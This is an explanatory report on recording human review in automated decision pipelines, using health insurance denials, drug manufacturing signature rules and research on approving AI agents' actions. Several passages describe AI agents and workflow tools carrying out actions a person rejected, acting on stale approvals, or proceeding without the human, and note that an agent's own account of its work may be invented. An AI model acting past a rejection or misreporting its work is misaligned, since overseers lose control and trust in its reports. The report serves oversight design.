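# Logging human review as events in automated decision pipelines: evidence from regulated industries

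## Background: automated decisions, human checkpoints and audit evidence

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of computer steps that takes in information about a person or a transaction and produces a decision, such as paying a claim, blocking a transfer or releasing a batch of medicine. Pipelines may use fixed rules, statistical models or AI. Banks, drug makers, insurers, hospitals and public agencies often add a human checkpoint, where a person must review a proposed decision before or soon after it takes effect. Sometimes the law requires one. The organisation usually keeps some record of the review, which auditors, regulators and courts may later ask to see.

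Health insurance is a convenient example because American law spells out most of the steps and automation is already common. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states by the state insurance commissioners' association. Of those that responded, 84% use AI or machine learning somewhere in their health business.

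### A claim, from input to appeal

Suppose a woman in Arizona has a health plan that her employer bought from an insurer. After a hip operation she spends twelve days in a rehabilitation unit, and the hospital bills the insurer. The pipeline takes in the claim file, which includes diagnosis codes, dates and discharge notes. A model compares the file with past claims and the insurer's criteria, and recommends denying payment on the grounds that the stay was not medically necessary. The recommendation is now waiting in a queue and has not yet affected the patient.

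The insurer's medical director, a doctor, now opens the file. Since July 1, 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *20-3103. Denial of claims; review of claims* has required the medical director to review a medical-necessity denial individually before the insurer issues it. He must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". If he accepts the proposal, his recorded approval is a sign-off, whether or not he read the discharge notes. Rejecting or changing the proposal is an override.

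If the reviewer signs off on the denial, the insurer withholds the money and sends the patient a notice. The federal claims rule for employer plans, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), normally allows 30 days for a claim for care the patient has already received. The notice must give the specific reasons for the denial and the plan provisions behind them. If the denial is based on medical necessity, the notice must also explain the clinical judgment or offer that explanation free on request.

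The patient then has at least 180 days to appeal. The person who decides the appeal may not defer to the first decision, and may not be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. Because the denial rests on a medical judgment, the reviewer must also consult a health professional who had no part in the first decision. The patient can ask for copies of everything relevant to her claim, which the rule defines to include material the plan generated while deciding, even if nobody relied on it, and material that demonstrates compliance with certain required safeguards. Under that definition, she should be able to get both the model's recommendation and the record of the medical director's review. If the internal appeal fails, she can go to an external reviewer independent of the plan, or sue.

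State and federal rules both apply here only because her employer bought the plan from an insurer. KFF explains that plans private employers fund themselves are generally exempt from state insurance law, and that most workers with employer cover are in such plans. A patient in one of those plans, with the same hip problem and assessed by the same model, might be denied without review by an Arizona medical director.

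A close real-world parallel is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that technology companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain services, and that licensed clinicians must make the final review of any denial. The companies earn a percentage of the savings attributed to their reviews if they meet performance targets. Because this gives them a financial incentive to favour denial, the clinician's review is an important safeguard.

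### Where the person stands

The medical director's review is a form of approval before the decision takes effect, because no denial can be issued without it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, regards this as the stage where oversight can matter most, since a person can still stop the output before it does harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) concentrates on this stage for that reason. The review delays decisions and takes a doctor's time on every file.

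An insurer outside Arizona might send a denial immediately and have its medical director review the file the following week. This is tolerable when the bill is for care already provided, since the insurer can reverse a wrong denial by paying late. It is much worse for prior authorization, where the insurer decides before the patient receives care, because the patient may have gone without treatment by the time the medical director reads the file. An appeal is also a review after the denial takes effect, but it starts only if the patient objects.

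In review by sample, the medical director reads perhaps fifty of the week's thousand denials. EDPS accepts this as practical where volumes are high, but acknowledges that the harm may already have happened and that the review doesn't protect people whose files aren't drawn. An insurer can reduce the problem by drawing more files where the stakes are high or the model's confidence is low.

In supervision without case review, nobody examines individual files. Instead, an analyst tracks the model's denials by diagnosis, hospital and month, and can retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "systemic" oversight from real-time oversight of single outputs, and adds a compliance layer in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The analyst may notice that denials for hip patients have risen since spring,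 which no single file would reveal, but she does not intervene in individual cases. Her work is not a human checkpoint, since nobody has to look at any particular proposal.

Insurers can combine these arrangements, and regulators take the mix into account. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025) tells insurers to scale their controls to the risk for consumers, which depends partly on how far humans take part in the final decision. The arrangement to avoid is one with no human involvement at all. KFF describes a federal suit alleging that a large claims administrator denied claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing medical necessity for each one. The settlement set up a fund to compensate patients.

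### Four outcomes of a review

The model's proposal to deny is either right or wrong, judged by the medical facts and the terms of the plan. The medical director either accepts it or changes it. That gives four outcomes:

- Error caught: the denial was wrong, and he overrides it.
- Error missed: the denial was wrong, and he signs off.
- Correct proposal accepted: the denial was right, and he signs off.
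- Correct proposal wrongly changed: the denial was right, and he overrides it.

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick a signal out of noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs. Three rates follow from the four counts:

- Catch rate = errors caught ÷ all wrong proposals reviewed.
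- False override rate = correct proposals wrongly changed ÷ all correct proposals reviewed.
- Agreement rate = all proposals accepted, right or wrong ÷ all proposals reviewed.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which of these an organisation reports. Two doctors each review 1,000 proposed denials, of which 100 are wrong. Doctor A reads the files. Doctor B overrides every tenth proposal without opening the file, and happens to override the same share of right and wrong proposals.

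| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 10 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 90 |
| Correct proposals accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Correct proposals wrongly changed | 20 | 90 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False override rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 180 |

The two doctors have the same agreement rate, but Doctor A cuts the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 40, while Doctor B raises it to 180. The insurer would have done better with no reviewer than with Doctor B.

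Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Without review, the share of wrong decisions is *e*. With review, it is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the catch rate has to be more than nine times the false override rate. If one in a hundred is wrong, it has to be more than 99 times as high, so a doctor who wrongly changes just 1% of correct proposals would need to catch over 99% of the errors. The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce errors. This arithmetic treats all errors as equal, but a wrong denial may hurt a patient far more than a wrong payment hurts an insurer. An insurer or regulator who weighs them that way can reasonably accept several needless overrides for each error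 caught.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Over-reliance is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. A missed error does not prove automation bias, because the discharge notes may have been missing from the file, or the case may have been hard enough that the medical director would have denied it unaided. To address this ambiguity, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first reached the right answer alone and then changed it to match the machine's. An insurer can apply that test only if its system stores the medical director's own answer before showing the model's.

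Any system that stores both the proposal and the final decision can produce an agreement rate, but calculating the catch rate and the false override rate requires knowing which proposals were wrong. Appeals provide this information only for denials that patients contest. For other cases, the insurer has to pay for a second review of a sample of files, or add seeded errors (cases known to be wrong) to the queue to see whether reviewers detect them.

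### Logs, audit trails and controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) defines a log as a record of events in an organisation's computer systems. For the Arizona claim, one entry might hold a time, a user number, a claim number and the word "approved". That is roughly what NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997) recommends for any event record: when the event occurred, the user and command that initiated it, and the result.

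An audit trail is more demanding because it must be a chronological record from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what did what, and when. An outsider who picked up the claim two years later should be able to follow it from the hospital's bill through the model's recommendation and the doctor's review to the denial letter and the appeal. The most important part of the trail for this report is the review event, a structured, time-stamped record, with its own identifier, of who reviewed what, on what information, and with what result.

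In auditing, a control is a procedure meant to prevent errors or detect them in time. The medical director's review is a control, and so is a software lock that holds back the denial letter until he has finished. The weekly sample is a control meant to detect errors. A log entry about any of these is evidence that the control ran. People easily confuse a control with its evidence because a single click on "approve" can both complete the procedure and create the evidence for it.

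### Why regulated industries keep the record

Firms keep audit evidence partly because supervisors ask for it. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance says an insurer under examination can expect requests for documents on how it validates, monitors and audits its AI systems. The European insurance supervisor EIOPA (2025) includes both record-keeping and human oversight in its opinion on AI. Such requests have four aims: to assign responsibility, reconstruct events, deter misconduct and detect error, and a record that serves one of these aims well can fail at another.

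Assigning responsibility requires little more than a reliable record of who decided what, and when. The federal appeal rule depends on this record, since a plan cannot keep the first decision-maker and his subordinates out of the appeal unless it knows who he was. But an investigator trying to reconstruct events needs the file as it stood on the day, the version of the model and the documents the doctor opened. If the whole claims department shares one login, the trail may show every step in detail without identifying who was responsible.

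NIST reasons that people are less likely to get around the rules if they know that the system logs their actions. Even a log with little detail can have this effect while staff expect someone to look at it. It should discourage an insurer's doctor from approving a relative's claim. Logging does less to prevent inattention, because a two-second approval and a careful one may leave the same entry. It can also discourage overrides that are needed. EDPS points out that reviewers may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. If the insurer logs every override under the doctor's name but never counts the system errors he misses, it is safer for him to agree with the system.

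To detect errors, someone has to review many cases together. NIST says an audit trail is "of limited value without timely review of the logged data". Monthly statistics without names may show that the model has started to deny too many hip patients, but they would not help decide who should answer for any one denial.

There are three common views on how far these records can be trusted. The first is that recorded approval is a safeguard, because requiring a named person to approve each decision, in a record that nobody can alter undetected, makes the decision traceable and gives that person a reason to take care. The second is that case-by-case sign-off gives false assurance, because reviewers tend to go along with the machine and approve its errors. The third is that a review counts only when someone has measured whether the reviewers catch wrong proposals.

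## What distinguishes a logged review event from an approval step in a workflow

The simplest way to record a medical director's sign-off is a status field on the claim. The director clicks a button and the software changes "pending" to "approved". If a colleague or a nightly job later resets the field, the database keeps only the newest value. The field doesn't show which recommendation the director saw, and the program that prints denial letters may never read it.

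Logging each click has limited value. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved or which policy applied at the time. Such logs describe the past, but "they do not authorize the next action".

A review event is a separate record that the system adds for each review and never edits. It is a first-class event if staff can search for it, nobody can change it without leaving a trace, and later steps cannot run without it. An approval step that neither controls the outcome nor leaves usable evidence has no real function in the workflow, even if it is prominent in the process diagram.

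### What a review event contains

| Field | Content | First review of the Arizona claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for this review | R1 |
| Case | The claim under review | Claim 5521 |
| Proposal and hash | The exact recommendation, with a code computed from its text | P1: deny all twelve days; hash a41f… |
| Model version | The model that made the recommendation | Version 4.2 |
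| Information shown | A fixed copy of what the reviewer had on screen | File F1: bill, diagnosis codes, discharge notes |
| Reviewer and authority | Who decided, and what entitled them to | The medical director, under the insurer's rule for medical-necessity denials |
| Times | When the reviewer opened the file and when they decided | 14:02 and 14:09 |
| Decision | Approve, reject, modify, escalate or time out | Approve |
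| Reason | The grounds, in the reviewer's words | Notes show no need for inpatient rehabilitation |
| Scope and expiry | What the decision permits, and until when | One denial letter for P1, within seven days |
| Resulting effect | What the system then did | A later event that cites R1 |

The hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from the proposal's text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing "twelve days" to "eleven days" gives a different one. The letter program can compare two codes to check that it is about to send what the doctor approved.

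The information shown is probably the hardest field to fill in accurately. A link to the claim file is not enough, because the file may change. Bindschaedler and colleagues store a fixed copy of the evidence, along with the version of the software that displayed it, so that an investigator can recreate the screen. They acknowledge that the copy still leaves out anything the reviewer learned elsewhere. If the medical director phoned the hospital, for example, the call will be recorded only in his written reason.

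Escalating a case passes it to someone else and does not yet permit any action. A time-out means nobody decided before the deadline, so the event has no reviewer. When a reviewer modifies a proposal, the record needs separate hashes for the original, the change and the result. Otherwise an appeal reviewer could not tell which words came from the model and which from the doctor.

An analyst can use the two times to calculate how long the file was open, but can't tell from them whether anyone read it. The effect comes last and needs its own event because nobody is allowed to add to R1 after the letter has gone out.

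### Five tests

A record can have all these fields and still be decoration. Five tests separate the two.

1. The decision governs the effect. The letter program must be unable to send a denial until it finds a matching review event. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe how this fails with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. A person who approved a code change used to hold the login that put it into effect. Now the agent may hold that login while the person reads the change in another window, and it can go ahead without her. Their remedy is to give the login only to a small program that checks the record first.

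2. The decision refers to one exact version. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a person who approves the payment of an invoice, after which the vendor is blocked. A system that looked only for "invoice 4711, approved" would still pay. The invoice has not changed, but a fact on which the approval depended has, so the approval has to lapse.

3. The event names an authorised person. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe how the design company MewDesign manages AI coding agents through GitHub, a site where teams store and review code. The company's automation posts there under an account that belongs to a human, so the author field cannot reliably separate a person's words from a machine's. If that account may also give approvals, the record does not prove that a person gave one. Separate logins are the minimum, and drug makers and others must also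 follow rules on electronic signatures.

4. Nobody can alter the event silently. The status field fails this test the first time someone overwrites it. A log fails too if the people or programs it covers can edit it without leaving a trace.

5. Cases that nobody reviewed appear as unreviewed. On GitHub, a required check that ends as "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied, as Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, warn. A change can therefore go through with every light green although the check never ran. The insurance equivalent is a denial that goes out because the deadline passed and nobody objected.

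The fifth test also covers cases that a rule exempts from review, and the record should include the rule's name. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 236,532 past translations from Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, to see what would happen if some skipped human review. One rule exempted short, apparently low-risk passages. In roughly 63% of the cases it exempted, the outcome differed from the human's decision. The researchers could trace the problem to that rule because each exempted case was labeled with its name. If the system had marked them all "approved", they would have looked like successful reviews.

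### The Arizona claim as a sequence of events

Suppose the hospital forgot to send the patient's therapy notes with its bill, and they arrive after the medical director has signed off.

| Event | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:12 | The bill arrives. The system saves the claim file as F1. |
| 2 | 09:13 | The model proposes denying all twelve days (P1). |
| 3 | 14:02 | The medical director opens P1 and F1. |
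| 4 | 14:09 | Review R1: he approves P1. |
| 5 | 16:40 | The hospital sends the therapy notes. The system saves the new file as F2. |
| 6 | 16:41 | The model proposes denying only days nine to twelve (P2). |
| 7 | 17:00 | The letter program looks for an approval of P2, finds only R1, and sends nothing. |
| 8 | Tuesday 10:15 | The medical director opens P2 and F2. |
| 9 | 10:31 | Review R2: he changes the proposal to deny only days eleven and twelve (P3), and gives his reason. |
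| 10 | 10:32 | The letter program matches P3 to R2, sends the letter, and records that it has used R2. |

With a status field, event 7 would not have happened. The claim would still have been "approved" on Monday evening, and the program would have sent a denial that no doctor had seen. Anyone who checked later would have found a doctor's approval on the claim. R1 stays in the log after Tuesday because it accurately records the doctor's decision on Monday, but it no longer permits any action.

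Pang and colleagues describe a similar case at MewDesign, where a code change already had an approval and passing test results when a later review produced a new version. The old approval and results lapsed. When the automated checks turned out to refer to an earlier state of the code, the workflow stopped instead of reusing them. This is a single episode, and the system's designer also analysed it, but it shows the rule working on real code.

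Strict matching causes delays. In the same project, an approver added his own words to the required approval phrase. The system did not accept it, and the exact phrase arrived about two hours later. An insurer that hashed the whole letter would likewise need a new review after correcting a misspelled street name.

The obvious fix is to hash only the parts relevant to the decision, such as the days denied, the reasons and the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues do something similar when they reuse old decisions, using a written policy that lists the differences that do not matter. They warn that a policy that ignores too much will apply an old decision to a case it does not fit. The safe course is to leave a detail out of the hash only when someone can explain why no reviewer would care about it.

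### Append-only storage and hash chains

In append-only storage, the system can add events but cannot edit or delete them. If the medical director realises on Wednesday that he gave the wrong reason in R2, he adds a correction that points to R2, and both stay in the log. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) specify this arrangement for banks' security teams in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, but have not yet tested their design.

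A setting in the database is only as trustworthy as the administrator who controls it. A hash chain adds a way to detect tampering. For the ten events above it works as follows:

1. The system writes event 1 in a fixed format and computes its hash, *h*₁.
2. It joins the text of event 2 to *h*₁ and hashes the two together, which gives *h*₂.
3. It continues in the same way, so that *h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁), where *e*ₙ is the text of the new event, H is the hash formula and ‖ means "joined to".
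4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored ones.

If someone changes "approves" to "rejects" in event 4, the stored *h*₄ no longer matches the text. If they also replace *h*₄, *h*₅ no longer matches, because the system computed it from the old *h*₄. To hide the change, they have to recompute every value from *h*₄ to *h*₁₀.

An administrator with full access can rewrite the chain in well under a second. The chain therefore protects against insiders only if the insurer regularly gives the latest hash to someone it does not control, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor holds the original *h*₁₀, it will not match the final hash of the rewritten chain. The outside copy also exposes a simpler form of tampering, deleting events 9 and 10. The remaining eight events still form a valid chain, so only someone who knows there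 were ten will notice.

Hashing does nothing about false or missing entries. If the medical director approves a file without reading it, the hash chain still preserves that approval. Kainan and Hershman similarly point out that a valid digital signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its contents are true or complete.

Privacy law may require an insurer to delete patient files, so insurers can keep the files elsewhere and put only their hashes in the chain. After a deletion, the chain can still be verified, but an investigator can no longer see what the doctor saw unless someone else has kept a copy.

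### Whether the decision controls the outcome

The best evidence on the first two tests comes from *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which examines what agent software does after a person has decided. Under its requirements, the software must stop rejected work, and a forbidden effect counts as a failure even if the system later reverses it. The software must also finish approved work within a set number of steps, as long as the work is still possible, its conditions still hold and nobody has withdrawn the approval. The outstanding work is whatever the latest decision authorises, minus what the evidence shows to be complete.

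They run each case twice from the same starting point, once with "approve" and once with "reject", then inspect the resulting orders, payments or messages rather than asking another AI to judge the outcome. Both runs are needed because either test alone is trivial to pass. In 100 retail cases, a program that never acted would stop all the rejected work but complete none of the approved work, while one that always acted would complete all the approved work but stop none of the rejected work.

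They first tested three AI models on the 100 pairs of retail cases, which involved tasks such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. None carried out a rejected action in 300 attempts, but seven of the 300 approvals remained unfinished. In one case, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. At least one of the seven was defensible, because the agent had found a price difference and paused to tell the customer.

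The software around the models did worse. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, can pause a task to wait for a person and restore it afterwards. When the pause fell where parallel branches joined or where the software chose a route, CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved effects. The approvals had been stored, but after the task was restored, the scheduler no longer treated some of the approved steps as pending. All 672 rejections held. When the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approvals went through. Google's Agent Development Kit had a narrower fault. It carried out two approved cancellations if the person approved them in separate replies, but only one if the person approved both in the same reply.

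Another framework, Agno, failed the test of exact versions. In a simulated bank, the customer approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. A different payment then reduced the balance, but Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases with each of the three models. It also made four transfers per model that the customer had called off, because it acted on the old confirmation before processing the new message.

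Finally, the researchers looked at n8n, a tool for linking applications into automated workflows. From 5,606 public workflows they picked 100 whose approval paths they could interpret, and 59 of these allowed a fair comparison. After a rejection, 55 stopped and four acted anyway. Three of the four never tested the reviewer's answer. One of these sent a customer a reply, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly and then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would pass an inspection that checked only whether the workflow contained an approval step, so they are clear cases of workflow decoration.

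In the Arizona pipeline the model proposes denials, so the medical director favours the patient when he rejects one. A workflow like the four in n8n would still deny the claim after he rejected the denial. One with CrewAI's fault might accept his decision to pay but never send the money. His logged decision would look normal in either case, so an auditor has to trace each review event to its effect.

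These figures are not industry failure rates, because the researchers deliberately chose cases that seemed likely to go wrong. The CrewAI runs came from 42 retail tasks on one version of the software, and many repeated the same actions. For n8n, four failures in 59 are consistent with an underlying rate of about 3% to 16%, even before allowing for how the researchers picked the workflows. All the effects took place in copies or simulated services. Scripts supplied the decisions, so the study doesn't test whether human reviewers make good ones. It does establish that common tools can store a decision without making it control what the workflow does.

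### Proposals for approving AI agents' actions

Several groups have proposed ways to close this gap, mostly for software development. Pang and colleagues treat an approval as a single-use receipt. It is valid only if a trusted person issued it for the specific target and exact version, the action falls within its scope, and nothing has happened since to make it stale. At MewDesign, five code changes reached the stage where they needed such a receipt for release to a test system. Three went ahead and two stopped. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the code could still change in the moment between the check and the action.

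Bindschaedler and colleagues check four things just before an irreversible action:

- The workflow actually passed through the required human checkpoint on its way to this action.
- The decision relied on the same version of the policy, and the same state of the log, that the system fixed at the start.
- The item matches the hash of what the reviewer approved.
- Any decision reused from an earlier case, or made by a rule, meets the policy's conditions for doing so.

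A reused decision gets a new record that points back to the original, so nobody can mistake it for a fresh review. The component that checks for missing checkpoints classified all 999 artificial test workflows correctly. The evaluation also included records rebuilt from 271,035 past decisions in three public datasets, none of which contained proof of the reviewers' credentials. The design has not been compared with an approval system in live use.

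Not every action needs such formal review. Fatouros and colleagues let reversible actions, such as looking up a threat, run unattended. They require an analyst's countersignature for medium-impact actions, and a named approval with a written justification for actions that are hard to undo or affect customers. This seems a sensible way to use reviewers' time, provided the log records which actions ran unattended.

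Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a signed statement that links a finished piece of work to the full logs of the AI sessions behind it. The statement must name an owner, but naming a reviewer is optional, which is right because some work has no reviewer. However, a careless reader could take the owner's name as evidence that the owner looked at the work, when it is only evidence of who must answer for it. In their example of fully autonomous coding, the record names a responsible employee although nobody watched the sessions.

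All these designs keep the approval outside the agent's control, because an agent's own account comes from the system under review and may be mistaken, incomplete or invented.

### What existing formats can express

An organisation does not have to invent its own format. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it does not specify a layout for a review event.

Event sourcing is a way of building software in which the system stores every change as an event and works out the current state by replaying those events. The Arizona sequence is an example. Event sourcing suits review events well because the history is the primary record and the software derives the "approved" status from it. But the developer still has to choose the fields and make the letter program check them.

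Process-mining logs are simpler. Each line records a case number, an activity, a time and often the person who performed it, and analysts use thousands of these lines to reconstruct how work is actually done. Analysts can quickly find denial letters with no review logged before them, but without extra fields they cannot tell whether a review concerned an earlier version of the proposal.

*PROV DM*, a data model from the web standards body W3C, describes where things came from in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the Arizona claim, the proposal is an entity, the review is an activity and the doctor is an agent. The model can record the doctor's role, the plan he followed and the person on whose behalf he acted. It can also record that P3 is a revision of P2, or that an approval has expired. It has no standard terms for approving or rejecting, so each organisation has to add its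 own, and two insurers' records may not match.

Hospitals are more likely to encounter FHIR, the health data standard published by HL7. In the draft of FHIR's sixth release, HL7's *Resource Provenance* has fields for the exact version of a record, the person (the "agent"), their role, the reason, the time, the policy and a digital signature. Only the record and the agent are compulsory, so a valid entry may lack a time, a reason and a signature, although implementers can require more. The Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform uses the format to carry a practitioner's signature on a document, linked to their professional role.

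FHIR also has a tag for data that AI helped to produce. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* notes that the tag does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output, and adds further codes for such details. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports that two German medical practices with about ten doctors already use a related set-up. An AI turns speech into suggested entries for the patient's record, and the system saves them with a provenance record after a doctor approves them. Because only approved entries are saved, a rejected suggestion would leave no provenance record unless the practice logs it separately. The practice would need those rejections too to measure how often its doctors overrule the AI.

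## The case for recorded approval: named people, fixed records and traceable decisions

Drug regulators have relied on recorded approval for decades, and the case for it holds even when reviewers miss errors. Suppose a company makes blood-pressure tablets, and in March a pharmacist finds that some from a November batch are too weak. Someone had weighed out too little of the active ingredient, and neither the second person who confirmed the weight nor the reviewer who approved the batch caught the mistake.

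The batch record is still worth having. It names the three people, so the company can ask them what happened. It also shows which scale they used and which other batches were weighed on it that week, so the company can recall four batches instead of a year's production. If the scale was faulty, the company can replace it, and if the same checker appears in several such cases, it can retrain her. A worker tempted to invent a weighing knows that the entry will carry his name and that he cannot change it unnoticed.

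Even when reviewers miss many errors, recorded approval still produces a fixed record that names the approver and makes the decision traceable. Opponents of recorded approval therefore have to show more than a low catch rate. They also have to show that nobody uses the records, or that people drop better checks because they trust the approval.

### Two people for each important step

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) manufacturing rules for finished medicines, published in the eCFR as *Part 211* (1978), require one person to add each ingredient and a second to verify it. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 211.103 Calculation of yield* (2013) also requires one person to calculate the yield, the amount produced compared with the amount expected, and a second to verify it. The batch record must identify who performed each significant step and who supervised or checked it, according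 to FindLaw's *§ 21.211.188 Batch production and control records*.

Under the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the company's quality control unit must then review and approve all production and control records before the company releases the batch. If the yield is outside its limits and nobody can explain why, the company must investigate that batch and any others that may share the problem.

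If a machine adds the ingredient, the rules require only one person, who verifies what the machine did. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) applies the same principle to yields and other significant steps. Insurers and banks that have a person review an AI model's output use much the same arrangement.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because a worker can check that a machine added five kilograms of powder by reading a scale, while a medical director checking a proposed denial has to redo at least part of the judgment. A second-person check is easiest to defend when the second person can measure something independently.

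### What a signature has to state

The eCFR's *Part 11* (1997) sets out when the FDA will treat electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper records and handwritten signatures. Companies must use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

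A signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. In the Arizona claim, "approved" could mean that the medical director vouched for the medical judgment, or only that he passed the file on. Once he has signed under "review", he cannot easily say later that he only passed the file on.

The company must also link each signature to its record so that nobody can remove it or copy it onto another record by ordinary means. Each signature belongs to one person, whose identity the company must verify first. The company must set up its system so that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together.

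Besides record-keeping, Part 11 requires authority checks, so that only authorised people can sign or perform an operation, and, where appropriate, system checks that enforce the order of steps. A company that applies both properly can stop a batch from moving on until the right person has signed, which is the first thing that distinguishes a review event from a step that has no effect on the process.

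The FDA's rule requires companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for what they do under their signatures. When the FDA issued the rule, it said these policies were meant to deter falsification (Federal Register, 1997). Like any logging of staff actions, recording signatures does more to prevent fraud than inattention.

EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, has asked regulators whether every approval needs a formal signature when the system already identifies the person who acted. A signature adds little to the audit trail for a corrected typing error, but when a batch is released, it adds the signer's own statement of what they are taking responsibility for, which a user ID and timestamp do not provide.

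### The European rules

The EU equivalent is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of its guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It is strictest about the final decision to release a batch. Only a Qualified Person, an expert whom EU law makes personally responsible for certifying batches, may certify the release, and the system must record who did so. It is looser than the American rule on audit trails, and requires companies only to consider building them in, based on risk. It also allows validated software, instead of a second operator, to check critical data entered manually.

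In 2025 the Commission consulted on a much stricter revision together with PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates.

| | Part 11 (1997) | Annex 11 (2011) | Draft revision (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | Required | To consider, according to risk | Required, and always switched on |
| Reason for a change | Not required | Required for GMP data | The system must ask for it |
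| Meaning of the signature | Required | Not mentioned | Required; the system asks for it where applicable |
| Link to the record | Nobody can move the signature by ordinary means | Permanent | Permanent; a record changed after signing must appear unsigned |
| Review of the trail | No routine review required | Regular | By someone not involved in the work, normally before release |

The draft treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. Its rule on changed records is another form of the exact-version test. For companies that sign on paper, the draft suggests printing a hash of the electronic record on the signature page.

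The last row probably matters most because, as NIST noted, an audit trail is of little use if nobody reviews it in time. The draft acknowledges that reading every entry may not be effective and tells reviewers to target the riskiest changes and, above all, to verify the reasons for them. The final version may take a while. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* in April that the drafters had sorted around 2,900 comments on the revision but had not yet reviewed them in detail.

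### When the operator is checking a model

A second draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, deals directly with people who act on a model's output. It covers AI in "critical" manufacturing uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including large language models, should not be used for critical work, and when it is used for other work, qualified staff must take responsibility for making sure its outputs are suitable.

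The key provisions apply where a model informs an operator's decision and the company has tested the model less thoroughly as a result. The company must write the operator's responsibility into the description of the model's intended use. It must monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. It must also keep records of the process, and it may have to review or test every output under a written procedure, depending on the risk and how well it tested the model.

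The consultant Sachin Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that a company may test the model less if it documents and monitors the human reviewer as part of the process. Bhandari thinks overseeing the reviewer is harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Another clause of the draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company has to measure how well its people do the job now.

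This goes further than Part 11, which does not require measuring a reviewer's performance. But "consistent" is an odd word, because an operator who accepts every output is perfectly consistent. Unless the company also checks the operator's decisions against known answers, it could satisfy the wording without learning anything about the catch rate.

Bhandari gives an example from a client whose AI tool classified deviations, which are departures from the approved manufacturing process, by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company later compared the results by site, it found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, though some should have been high risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing,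 the tool gave a low score.

Both sides can use this case. The people who gave the approvals had the right expertise but caught none of the errors. The company found the problem only because it had months of classifications on file and could sort them by site. It then required a formal assessment before anyone used the tool at a new site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, with no figures, but it shows how records can help correct errors that every reviewer missed.

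Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari wrote on November 4, 2026. The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports a plan to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, while the *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), put publication in early 2027.

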